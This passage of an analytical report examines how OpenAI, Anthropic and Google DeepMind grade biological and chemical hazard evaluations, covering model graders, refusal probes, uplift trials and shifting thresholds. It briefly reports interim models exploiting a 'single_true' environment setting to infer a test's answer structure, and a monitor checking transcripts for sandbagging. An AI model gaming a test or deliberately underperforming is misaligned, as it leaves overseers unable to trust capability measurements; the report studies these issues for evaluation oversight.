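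The scores mattered more for GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the GPT-6 family. OpenAI decided that Luna did not need the Critical tests because it had scored below an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every High test. Two of those four tests are short-answer, so grading by a model probably affected which further tests OpenAI ran. The risk that grading errors changed the decision is small if the same grader scored both models, since a consistent error tends to preserve their order. The risk is greater if OpenAI changed the grader between them. In the Astra card, OpenAI cautions that changes to graders over time make scores from different cards hard to compare. That caution concerns its safety tests for disallowed content, but the same problem would affect biology tests.

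Some results are close to the threshold. Luna scored 38.6% on TroubleshootingBench, 2.2 points above it, a difference of three or four questions out of 156.

ProtocolQA's grader may soon matter more. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because it thinks models may be close to the maximum useful score. Retiring them would leave ProtocolQA as the only written test at the High level. It is also the only one of the four High tests on which Astra is still below the threshold.

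OpenAI's description of TroubleshootingBench as nearly saturated is odd, since Astra scored 48.44%. OpenAI may only mean that its models have been above the expert threshold for so long that the test no longer helps with the decision. But if it means that the models cannot score much higher, many of the remaining questions must be ambiguous or have reference answers too narrow for a correct response to match. An expert review of Astra's failed answers would show which of these is true and how strict the grader is.

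### Counting refusals as correct

Astra refuses many more biology questions than earlier models did. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that rarely refuses, but for the High tests in the Astra card, OpenAI reports scores from a model that did refuse. To adjust for refusals, it also reports a second score that counts each refusal found by "probes" as a correct answer. OpenAI describes this score as a conservative upper bound on the model's performance.

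The table gives both scores. The last column is a third estimate, calculated from the published figures by assuming that all refused questions scored zero and then excluding them. SecureBio also excludes refused questions when it reports its own tests of OpenAI's models.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Refusals counted as correct | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% | 60% |
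| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (108) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% | 43% |
| Tacit knowledge (60) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% | 86% |
| TroubleshootingBench (156) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% | 57% |

OpenAI says Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, but without the adjustment it exceeded two. On the tacit-knowledge test, the probes identified 16 refusals and OpenAI counted them as correct, which raised Astra's score from 38 out of 60 (63.33%) to 54 (90.00%). Astra needed ten of those 16 to reach the threshold of 48, and it would have got about 14 right if it had answered them as accurately as the other questions. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Astra has reached expert level on this test, even if the probes mistook a few wrong answers for refusals.

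On TroubleshootingBench, the adjustment adds 15 points, or about 23 questions, but Astra was already above the threshold without it. OpenAI attributes the large changes in reported scores mostly to its safety training, not to a change in capability. This is plausible, but readers can't easily check it without knowing the probes' accuracy, because the size of the adjustment depends entirely on what the probes flag.

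OpenAI gives no error rate for the probes with these results and does not describe how they work. In machine-learning research, a probe is usually a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, but the word can be used more loosely. A probe that flags an honest wrong answer as a refusal raises the adjusted score. The score is still an upper bound, but the error can push a model over a threshold it has not reached. A probe that misses a refusal lowers the adjusted score, which is then no longer an upper bound.

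Missed refusals are the more worrying mistake, and OpenAI's training methods may make them more common. It now trains models to give "safe completions", which are general answers without the dangerous detail, where older models would have refused outright. A grader gives these vague answers few marks, and a probe may classify them as ordinary attempts. OpenAI states that it counts both refusals and safe completions as successes on the tacit-knowledge test, but it mentions only refusals for the two written tests, where a vague answer is hardest to tell from an ignorant one.

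Missed refusals alone are unlikely to explain why Astra scored below the 54% threshold on ProtocolQA. The published scores fit 134 correct answers out of 324, plus 13 that the probes flagged as refusals. Even with those 13 counted as correct, Astra would reach 54% only if the probes had missed at least 28 other refusals, which would mean they caught fewer than a third of the total. An overly strict grader could also have kept Astra below the threshold. Assuming the grader rejects 97% of wrong answers, it would need to have failed about a quarter of Astra's correct answers on the unadjusted score, but only about a fifth once the 13 refusals count as correct. A combination of smaller errors in the grader and the probes would be enough, and OpenAI publishes no error rate for either.

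The refusal adjustment is also missing from some results. For GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI published one score per test and did not say whether the scores included refusals. On tacit knowledge, Sol got 79.2% against a threshold of 80%, less than one question short, so adjusting for a single refusal would have put it over. This had no practical effect because OpenAI treats Sol as High, but a reader who counts crossed thresholds would get the wrong number.

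OpenAI had less need for the adjustment with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which it trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and released only to approved organisations. Testing a model like this measures capability more directly.

### Tests scored against laboratory data

OpenAI's tests for the Critical level ask models to predict or design biological molecules. There were three of these tests until 2026. In the Astra card, OpenAI retired two, reporting their results for the last time, and added three new ones.

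OpenAI retired one test because its software gave away a clue. The model received five candidate proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target. It was not supposed to know that only one ever did. The test required no grader's judgement, and OpenAI's staff found the problem only by reading the transcripts. Some interim versions of the model had worked out that there was a single binder from the name of a setting in the test environment, which contained "single_true". A model that knows this can score 20% by guessing, against a threshold of 30%. The final version of Astra scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

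In the other retired test, Astra designed DNA sequences meant to bind to certain proteins, and neural networks, mainly from a family called BPNet, graded them by estimating how strongly each would bind. The test compared Astra's designs with those of a simple, freely available design program. Astra won 11.27% of the comparisons, against a threshold of 90%.

OpenAI said it dropped the test because a better score would only show that BPNet rated the designs highly, and nobody had established that they would bind in a laboratory. It expected real biological skill to become harder to tell from imitation of BPNet's mistakes as models improved.

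The same reasoning applies to written answers marked by a language model. The score measures what the grader accepts, and a more capable model may get better at producing answers that look right to the grader. The comparison is not exact, because a model that marks short answers normally has a reference answer written by a person, while BPNet had only its own predictions. But OpenAI objected that nobody had independently checked BPNet's judgements, and OpenAI has published no such check for the graders of ProtocolQA or TroubleshootingBench.

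In all four current tests, the model predicts experimental measurements that scientists have already made, and a program calculates how close the predictions are.

| Test | Source of the data | Measure | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of a virus used in gene therapy | Dyno Therapeutics | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
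| Effect of mutations on a human protein | Velocity Bio, unpublished | Mean R² over three assays | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| Entry of viruses into host cells | Academic researchers, unpublished | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria | Unpublished experiment | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

Where OpenAI tested both the ordinary and the helpful-only version of Astra, the table shows whichever result was closer to the threshold. The helpful-only version did slightly better on the tests of cell entry and viral evolution but worse on the human protein test, scoring 0.35 to the ordinary version's 0.40. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology, since no score crossed its threshold.

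This design solves several of the problems with written tests. There is no rubric to interpret or grader to validate, wording and length make no difference, and repeating the calculation on the same predictions gives the same score. Using a helpful-only model should also remove most of the need for probes, and using unpublished data makes it unlikely that the model has seen the answers. For the human protein, which scientists have studied extensively, OpenAI also excluded the best-known mutations from the part the model had to predict.

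Laboratory data also has errors. Repeated measurements of the same sample rarely agree perfectly, which limits the score that even a perfect model could reach. A correlation of 0.60 may be close to the maximum for a noisy assay but modest for a precise one. OpenAI does not report how well repeated measurements agreed, which would be the equivalent of an agreement figure for a grader. It also does not give the formula for the composite score in the cell-entry test, so outsiders cannot tell how much a poor ranking or an inaccurate prediction lowers the score.

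### How the Critical thresholds were chosen

The largest remaining judgement is where to set the threshold. The thresholds for the written tests are tied to experts' scores, but no panel of experts has taken the new tests. OpenAI calls the thresholds for its three new tests preliminary and says they were difficult to set. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the viral-evolution test it also used a statistical baseline built from earlier experimental results. It set the threshold for the gene-therapy test with guidance from staff and outside experts. OpenAI does not publish the 14 experts' answers or how much they disagreed, so readers cannot know whether the 0.75 threshold for cell entry reflects broad agreement or the middle of a wide range.

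The choice of threshold could have mattered most on the gene-therapy test. All three models in the table scored between 0.528 and 0.534, while a simple baseline using a public protein model scored 0.288. All three would have crossed a threshold of 0.50 instead of 0.60, and OpenAI would then have had to weigh that result against the other tests. Astra is further from the threshold on those tests. In the test of viral evolution, the gap is 3.18. If the score is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, Astra gave the mutations that actually occurred about one twenty-fourth of the probability that the threshold requires.

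OpenAI has published two different sets of thresholds for the retired tests. In the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card of June 2026, it proposed 50% for the protein-binding test, reasoning that errors add up over the many steps of a biological project, and 80% for the DNA test. Three months later, in the Astra card, it gave the thresholds it had used "in the past" as 30% and 90%, based on a survey of 20 experts and its own specialists, and did not mention the earlier figures. Astra scored 0.0% and 11.27%, far below either set of thresholds, so the change did not affect the outcome.

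The tests also may not measure the right thing, since OpenAI treats all four as proxies. The virus in the evolution test infects bacteria, not people, and the cell-entry experiment used existing proteins and viruses that could not reproduce. OpenAI acknowledges that these tasks are less directly relevant to a threat than the design problems they stand in for. Harmless data makes the experiments safer to run and easier to describe in public, but it leaves the meaning of a score of 0.45 more open to dispute.

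All four tests also fall under what OpenAI calls novel design. At a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, OpenAI identified five bottlenecks that an expert making a new threat would face. The first on its list was creative ideation, or coming up with the idea. There is no laboratory measurement to compare a new idea with, so to test a model's ideation, OpenAI would need human experts to judge its proposals, or a model grader that had been checked against human experts.

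## Anthropic's biology results

Anthropic has people grade more of its important biology tests than OpenAI does. In the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Anthropic reports that the consultancy Deloitte graded its main human experiment and that outside experts graded a set of 33 knowledge questions. Anthropic does not name a model grader for its written biology tests in that card or in the cards for Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but it calls some of these tests automated, so a model very likely grades part of them.

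The cards up to February 2026 use older names for Anthropic's capability levels. The lower level, the ASL-3 threshold, describes the same capability as CB-1. The upper level, CBRN-4, concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, and CB-2 later replaced it. Most of Anthropic's tests are "rule-out" tests, in which a low score is evidence that the model lacks a capability. Anthropic also uses "rule-in" tests, in which a high score is evidence that the model has the capability. These are harder to run and usually involve people.

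### Who marks the Opus 4 tests

Software can score three of the ten biology tests in the Opus 4 card. Two are multiple-choice sets, one of virology troubleshooting questions that OpenAI also uses and one selected from a public benchmark of laboratory skills. The third requires a model to design DNA fragments that would get past the checks that synthesis companies run on orders. SecureBio, which wrote the third test, later described a version of it in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026). *ABC-Bench* checks each design with an algorithm and recommends this over marking by people or models because it is objective and repeatable.

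Anthropic made a mistake in reporting the DNA test results, even though software scored the test. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic said that the newer models had scored lower on one criterion and attributed this to differences in how they approached the technique. Three months later, in the Opus 4.1 addendum, Anthropic said that the earlier card had shown the scores for that criterion and one other incorrectly, so part of the drop may not have been real.

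Faculty.ai, a British AI company, helped write six short computational biology tasks, which Anthropic scored on a continuous scale so that a model could earn partial credit. Anthropic acknowledged that this complicated the grading and did not say what did the scoring. Its staff and Faculty's experts also read the transcripts by hand, which is the most thorough check on an automated biology test in the card. They found that models could get very high scores on some tasks by looking up or remembering published results instead of doing the analysis the test was meant to measure, and a grader that saw only the final answers would have given these runs full marks.

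Anthropic does not say who or what graded two other tests. In the long-form virology tasks, developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science, a model must design a workflow and write its laboratory protocols. The "creative biology" questions, also from SecureBio, are about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms.

Outside human experts graded the models' answers to 33 knowledge questions that Deloitte staff had written, using a separate rubric for each question. They compared these answers with those that novices, people with relevant degrees and specialists with doctorates had given in the summer of 2024. Anthropic would have treated the threshold as reached if a model did at least as well as the specialists on 27 questions, but Opus 4 beat them on 17.

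Anthropic added that it considered the scores unreliable because people had done the grading. This is surprising because researchers normally check a model grader by comparing it with human experts. If those experts disagree widely with each other, a model's close agreement with one of them is weak evidence that it grades well. But Anthropic did not report how often its graders disagreed, so readers can't tell whether the ten-question gap between Opus 4 and the threshold is wide or narrow. It also gave no such warning about its human experiment, which Deloitte graded with a rubric and which mattered much more to the decision.

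On the same 33 questions, the second version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, released in October 2024, scored 18, as did Claude Sonnet 3.7, so three generations of models scored within one question of each other. Scores on the multiple-choice virology test rose sharply over a similar period. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported that Claude had gone from below the expert score to well above it within a year. Models may have improved at troubleshooting but not at the knowledge Deloitte was testing, or the human marking may have been too noisy, or the rubrics too rigid, to show an improvement. An agreement figure would help to separate these explanations.

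The table shows what Anthropic discloses about grading in five system cards, including the one for Claude Mythos 5. It leaves out the tests with answer keys, the DNA test, and red teaming.

| Card | Date | Test | Human or model grader | Grader named? | Validation stated? | Agreement figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | Uplift trial, weapons acquisition | Human | Yes, Deloitte | No | No |
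| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 33 knowledge questions | Human | Only as external experts | No; Anthropic calls the scoring unreliable | No |
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | Long-form virology; creative biology | Not stated | No | No | No |
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | Short computational biology tasks | Not stated | No | Experts read transcripts | No |
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Long-form virology; creative biology | Not stated | No | No | No |
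| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Uplift trial, virology protocol | Not stated; Deloitte designed the rubric | No | No | No |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Long-form virology; creative biology | Not stated | No | No | No |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Uplift trial, creative biology | Human, several graders | Only by background | No | No |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Uplift trial, virology protocol | Not stated; Deloitte designed the rubric | No | No | No |
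| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Long-form virology; creative biology questions | Not stated | No | No | No |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Tabletop exercise on a crop disease | Human | Only by background | No | No |

Anthropic has since stopped reporting results for the 33 questions. The Opus 4.5 card lists them among its tests but gives no score. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic explains that it omitted tests that became saturated with Opus 4.5, meaning they could no longer rule anything in or out. Opus 4 fell ten questions short of the threshold, so either Opus 4.5 did much better or Anthropic dropped the questions for another reason, such as their unreliable marking.

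Anthropic names a model grader for one check on its hazard tests, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous capability evaluations and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for refusals, deliberate mistakes and half-hearted help. A researcher then reviewed the transcripts it had flagged. Reviewing only flagged transcripts can catch false alarms, but it can't show how often Sonnet 4.5 missed a model that was holding back.

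### The written half of the long-form tasks

The long-form virology tasks have two indicative thresholds. A score below 50% rules out the CB-1 capability, a score above 80% counts as a sign that the model has it, and anything in between calls for more testing. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task and 0.72 on the second, while Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635.

In the Opus 4.1 addendum, Anthropic splits these scores into a part for designing DNA or RNA sequences and a part for writing laboratory protocols. It does not explain how it combines the two parts, but the published figures are consistent with multiplying them.

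| Model and task | Sequence design | Protocol design | Product | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, task 1 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Opus 4.1, task 1 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Opus 4, task 2 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Opus 4.1, task 2 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Software can probably check a sequence, but a person or model has to grade a written protocol unless the answers follow a fixed format. In the first task, the models scored close to full marks on sequences, so nearly all the remaining difference came from the protocols. Opus 4 would have dropped below 80% on that task if its protocol score had been 0.81 instead of 0.85. On the second task, it would have risen above 80% if its protocol score had been 0.88 instead of 0.79. Dev and colleagues found that the most accurate grader in their main biology test differed from the experts' marks by 12% on average,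 so a model grader could plausibly make errors of this size.

The way Anthropic reports the first task also makes random grading errors matter more. The score is a "max of 5", presumably the best of five attempts. If the five attempts are equally good and the grader's marks vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest mark will be about 6 points too high on average. Part of a score of 0.83 could therefore be random grading error. Taking the median, as in STREAM's sample procedure, would remove most of this error. However, overestimating is safer than underestimating in a hazard test, and the best of several attempts is a reasonable estimate of what a persistent user could get.

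Later cards sometimes report these scores inconsistently. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic states that the model outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both tasks, but Opus 4.5 did so only on the second, with 0.912 against 0.88. On the first, it scored 0.845 against 0.89. Anthropic labels the 0.912 "pass@5" in that card, then compares it with a "max of 5" score for Opus 4.6 in the next one. Anthropic reports a score of 0.79 for Opus 4.6 on the first task, lower than both earlier models' scores, and describes that score as at the threshold.

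The Opus 4.1 release depended on these automated scores more than any other in the series. Anthropic ran no uplift trials or expert red teaming for it, and used automated tests to show that the model was only a small step beyond Opus 4. Because both models had the same safeguards, a grading error would have mattered only if it had hidden a jump towards the upper level. Anthropic used two biology results to rule this out. One was the creative biology score, which was 0.48 against 0.47 for Opus 4 and came from an unidentified grader.

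### How the first uplift trial worked

Anthropic's main evidence about CB-1 came from an uplift trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists only Anthropic as having run such a trial. Anthropic hired participants through two contracting firms and divided them into groups of eight to ten. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards.

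Anthropic had Deloitte mark the plans against a detailed rubric covering the main steps. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic divided each assisted group's score by the internet-only group's to get an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

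The upper threshold, an uplift of 5, was impossible to reach because the control group scored 25%. Even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4. Anthropic offered an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means the difference between the two scores, it was impossible too, because the most a group could gain was 75 percentage points. The trial could therefore rule out the capability but not confirm it.

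Opus 4's uplift was below the 2.8 limit, which on a strict reading ruled the capability out. Anthropic decided the result was too close to rely on. This was sensible, because the uplift would have been 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. Anthropic gives a range of plus or minus 13 points for the control group's average, but does not say in its account of the trial whether this is a standard deviation or a margin of error.

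Strict marking can make a model look more dangerous here, unlike on a short-answer test, because taking a fixed number of points off every plan increases the uplift. If Deloitte had marked every plan 4 points lower, the averages would have been 59% and 21%, and the uplift would have been 2.81. Cutting every score by the same proportion would leave the uplift unchanged. Anthropic gives no figures on how the markers' mistakes were distributed, so readers can't tell which way errors would push the result.

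The rubric also changed between rounds, but Anthropic restated Sonnet 3.7's uplift as 1.53 on Deloitte's updated rubric, so it can be compared with the figures for the two newer models.

Every participant's plan contained a critical failure. In the virology trials that followed, a critical failure is a mistake that would probably make a plan unworkable on its own. The average score is therefore a poor guide to whether any plan would have succeeded, and critical failures are an important part of the marking. In September 2025, Anthropic added that plans written with a Claude 4 model had substantially fewer critical failures than the control group's.

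Anthropic does not report how many people at Deloitte marked each plan, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which plans came from the assisted groups. Hiding each plan's group from the markers, known as blinding, would be particularly useful because experts might expect the assisted plans to be better. It would also be difficult to do well, because markers may recognise text copied from Claude and may reward a polished plan for its style. Rewriting all the plans in a uniform format before marking would reduce these problems.

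Anthropic also ran a small laboratory trial in 2024, in which eight people followed basic biology protocols with or without Claude. It found no evidence of uplift, and both groups did surprisingly well. With so few people and fairly easy tasks, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Participants had to carry out the work, so Anthropic did not need a rubric for a written plan.

### The virology trials and a moving threshold

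For the upper level, Anthropic asked people with doctorates to write a step-by-step protocol for a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric. Anthropic does not say who applied the rubric, so a model may have done some of the marking. However, Anthropic does not report using a model to mark this or any other uplift trial.

The markers counted up to 18 critical failures in each protocol. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic listed two results that it had decided in advance to treat as an important signal: an average score more than twice the control group's, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the assisted group.

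Opus 4.5 came very close to the first of these. The group using it averaged 0.668, an uplift of 1.97, which implies that the control group averaged about 0.339. The uplift would have reached 2 if the assisted group had averaged 0.01 higher, or if every protocol had been marked 0.01 lower, since 0.658 is twice 0.329. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold and planned to ask more virologists for feedback on the trial.

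Three months later, some of the figures had changed.

| Model that helped | Days allowed | Score in Opus 4.5 card | Score in Opus 4.6 card | Critical failures in Opus 4.5 card | Critical failures in Opus 4.6 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | Not stated | 0.403 | Not given | 9.57 | Not given |
| Opus 4 | 2 | 0.498 | 0.50 | 8.36 | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.668 | 0.61 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 | Not applicable | 0.52 | Not applicable | 6.6 |

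Opus 4's results are the same apart from rounding, but Opus 4.5's score fell by almost 6 points while its critical failures also fell slightly. Anthropic gives no reason. It might have had the protocols marked again, added participants or changed the rubric. If it had the same protocols marked again, the 6 points would be a rough measure of how much the marking varies, and that variation would be six times the gap between Opus 4.5 and the twofold threshold.

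Critical failures also vary with the time allowed. They fall from 8.4 with two days to 6.6 with three and 5.6 with four, whichever model was helping. Anthropic warns that the different conditions may explain some of the differences. It usually corrects for this by comparing each group with the control group from the same trial. That works for scores but not for critical failures, because their threshold is an absolute number.

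In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic also lowered that number from 4.5 to 1.8, which made the threshold harder to reach. It said that, after more analysis and discussion with experts, 1.8 seemed more representative of the obstacles people would face in a laboratory. When it described the previous threshold, it did not mention the twofold uplift in scores that Opus 4.5 had nearly reached.

The change in threshold affected the result for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview. *RSP Evaluations*, a page of notes on the model's April 2026 card, records an average of 4.3 critical failures in the group that used it, which is below the old threshold of 4.5 but far above the new one. The gap between 4.3 and 4.5 is small enough that grading could decide it, since in a group of ten it amounts to two failures across all the protocols. The same notes give average scores ranging from 0.27 for the control group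 to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. If these came from the same trial, the agent's score was about two and a half times the control group's.

There is a good argument for the stricter figure. One critical failure is probably enough to ruin a protocol, so the important number is how many protocols have none. If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 4.5 would leave about one protocol in 180 free of them, and an average of 1.8 would leave about one in seven. Real mistakes are not independent, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the old threshold could raise concern even when almost no protocol would work. Anthropic could avoid the issue by publishing the number of protocols without a critical failure. An average of 4.3 could mean that everyone made about four serious mistakes, or that most people made five and one person made none, which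 would be more worrying.

### How much graded scores count towards CB-1 and CB-2

In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic says that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer consider all the evidence before deciding whether a model has reached a level, so a test score does not settle the decision automatically. This leaves open how much the scores from unidentified graders contributed.

Model-graded results contributed a fair amount to Anthropic's CB-1 assessment in May 2025. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first long-form task, its only result above a rule-in threshold in the two tasks, and Anthropic said that the model's higher scores on both had increased its concern. The results on the knowledge questions suggested lower risk. However, the uplift trial result was close to its limit, and Deloitte's red-teamers reported substantially increased risk in parts of the process. Anthropic applied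 the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

The scores probably mattered more for Sonnet 4 than for Opus 4, because Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without those safeguards. If the long-form grader was too strict, it would have hidden a risk. Both of Sonnet 4's long-form scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule calls for more testing. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 below CB-1 largely because of evidence from people. Deloitte's red-teamers found it similar to Sonnet 3.7, and its uplift in the trial was 1.70. However, Anthropic ran the trial on an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable, so the result may understate the released model's uplift.

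In the Opus 4.6 card of February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its automated tests for the upper level were mostly saturated, so it relied mainly on uplift trials and expert red teaming. On SecureBio's creative biology questions, an automated test, Opus 4.6 scored 0.603, compared with 14% for biologists with doctorates on a subset of the questions. Expert judgement in one of the trials was less favourable. In that trial, 20 molecular biologists with doctorates spent up to 20 hours each on reports about novel workflows. The group using Claude scored about twice as high as the group without it, but the experts did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

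More than a dozen expert red-teamers reached a similar view. They found that Opus 4.6 sped up literature research and brainstorming but did not consistently offer original ideas. This is hard to reconcile with its score on SecureBio's test of creative biology, which was four times the expert score. The questions may reward knowledge of obscure facts more than invention, which would favor a model with a vast memory. The grader may also score fluent answers too highly. Anthropic treats the test as only a weak signal and has never set a threshold for it, so the grader's accuracy hardly affected the company's conclusion.

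Anthropic's account of grading in the creative biology trial was the fullest in any of its cards up to then. Several graders, including specialists and former government staff, evaluated each report independently. Independent grading stops graders from influencing one another and produces the data needed for an agreement statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, but Anthropic did not publish one. It also did not say whether the graders knew which participants had used Claude.

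Anthropic's June 2026 card covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which is the same model with safeguards for general release. Its biology assessment relies mostly on expert judgement. Anthropic treats the model as CB-1, although it finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes that threshold. On CB-2, it describes Mythos 5 as too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes to replace most world-class experts, but concedes that this may now be possible in a few areas.

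The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise graded by independent specialists. Six biologists with doctorates each teamed up with an expert in using language models. Each team designed a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist teams had outperformed all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

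Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Six teams are too few to be sure. If the teams' backgrounds made no difference, at least two generalist teams would come out ahead of every specialist team one time in five. The result is consistent with Anthropic's reading, but nobody in the exercise worked without the model, so it does not establish that the specialists would otherwise have won. The estimate of 40 to 95 days is the graders' opinion, not a measurement. It does not depend on a model grader, but as with the other expert-marked results, Anthropic gives no figure for how closely the graders agreed on quality or feasibility.

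For the uplift trial in the same card, five teams developed scenarios for a catastrophic attack. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. Anthropic had outside specialists grade the results independently against a standard rubric. In a separate red-teaming exercise, the experts who guided the model rated their own scenarios as largely feasible. The outside grades deserve more weight because people tend to think well of work they helped produce.

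Mythos 5's automated tests for CB-2 compare predictions and designs with measured results, as OpenAI's tests for its Critical level do. Anthropic worked on both of its tests with Dyno Therapeutics, which also supplied the data for one of OpenAI's. One of Anthropic's tests compares the model with 57 people recruited from the most skilled part of the American job market for machine learning in biology. *RSP Evaluations* reports that on sequence modelling, Mythos Preview on average beat the 75th percentile of these specialists but did not consistently match the 90th. These tests need no grader, but they don't cover the open-ended ideas on which the CB-2 judgement mostly depends.

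Some later conclusions rest partly on comparisons between models. Anthropic concluded in May 2026 that Opus 4.8 did not exceed the capabilities of its most capable model, and in July that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5. As with OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, any model-graded scores used in these comparisons are comparable only if the grader stays the same. The conclusions also depend on the earlier judgement about the stronger model being right, and Anthropic had been less sure than usual about Mythos 5, which it compared with Opus 5.

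### What Anthropic holds back

Anthropic says in the Opus 4 card that it does not publish some thresholds and results from its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests because they are sensitive. It shares the complete assessment with its outside red-teamers and the partners who test its models before release.

This is a good reason to withhold a rubric for acquiring a weapon, but it does not explain most of what is missing about grading. Anthropic publishes numerical thresholds and scores for nearly all the tests described here, even though its explanation covers them, but omits the grader's identity, the number of markers and their rate of agreement. In the first trial, it described its markers and named Deloitte without any apparent risk.

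The clearest case is the creative biology questions, which SecureBio designed around harmless organisms to avoid creating dangerous information. Secrecy about weapons therefore cannot be the reason for not saying how the answers are marked. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that naming the grader carries no risk of putting questions into the training data of future models, a possible worry for developers, and that publishing a single example carries much less of this risk than publishing a whole test.

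Sharing the full assessment with partners lets experts find mistakes that the public cannot see. Readers of the card would have more reason to trust the results if one of those partners stated publicly that it had checked the grading. Anthropic cites no such statement in its account of the Opus 4 biology tests.

By 2026, Anthropic had a second reason, besides secrecy, for giving less detail. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic says that it may analyse a threshold less thoroughly if the model has crossed it and the necessary safeguards are already in place, because the answer then matters less to its overall assessment of risk. This makes sense for CB-1, because once Anthropic treats a model as CB-1, a better-validated score on the long-form virology tasks would not change the safeguards. The reasoning doesn't extend to CB-2, where Anthropic has concluded that its models fall short of the threshold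 and a wrong answer would leave a model with too little protection. Human experts give the marks that matter for CB-2, and Anthropic could report how closely those experts agree without disclosing anything they read.

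## Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, and chemistry results at every developer

Most of the hazard scores that Google DeepMind and xAI publish come from multiple-choice tests, which software can mark against an answer key. Google DeepMind also asks its models open-ended questions about weapons, but it describes the answers in prose and gives no scores. The published scores are therefore easier to trust than OpenAI's short-answer results, but less informative about what a model could do for someone who has no list of answers to choose from.

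### Google DeepMind from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of commitments the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. The report Google published in June gave scores on three sets of chemical and biological questions. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, these were SecureBio's virology troubleshooting questions, three tests from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench collection, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test of knowledge that could contribute to weapons. All were multiple choice, so Google did not need a model to grade the answers. Google gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology scores, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not do in their cards that spring,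 but it left out human scores.

An answer key removes the grader's judgement, but the question format still affects the score. Google used a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to pick out every correct statement. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the easier version, but on the harder one o3 scored nine points higher than o1 (44% versus 35%).

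Google also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro open-ended questions and assessed the answers qualitatively, according to the November edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of how this works. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and uses several kinds of test.

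Google shuffled the answer options in the multiple-choice tests and asked each question several times, because a model may favour an option based on its position in the list. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better on LAB-Bench than earlier Gemini models, with a notable gain on genetic cloning questions over the previous best, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. It showed no significant change on the virology test. Google treats these scores as a weak signal because the knowledge tested is necessary but not sufficient for an attack.

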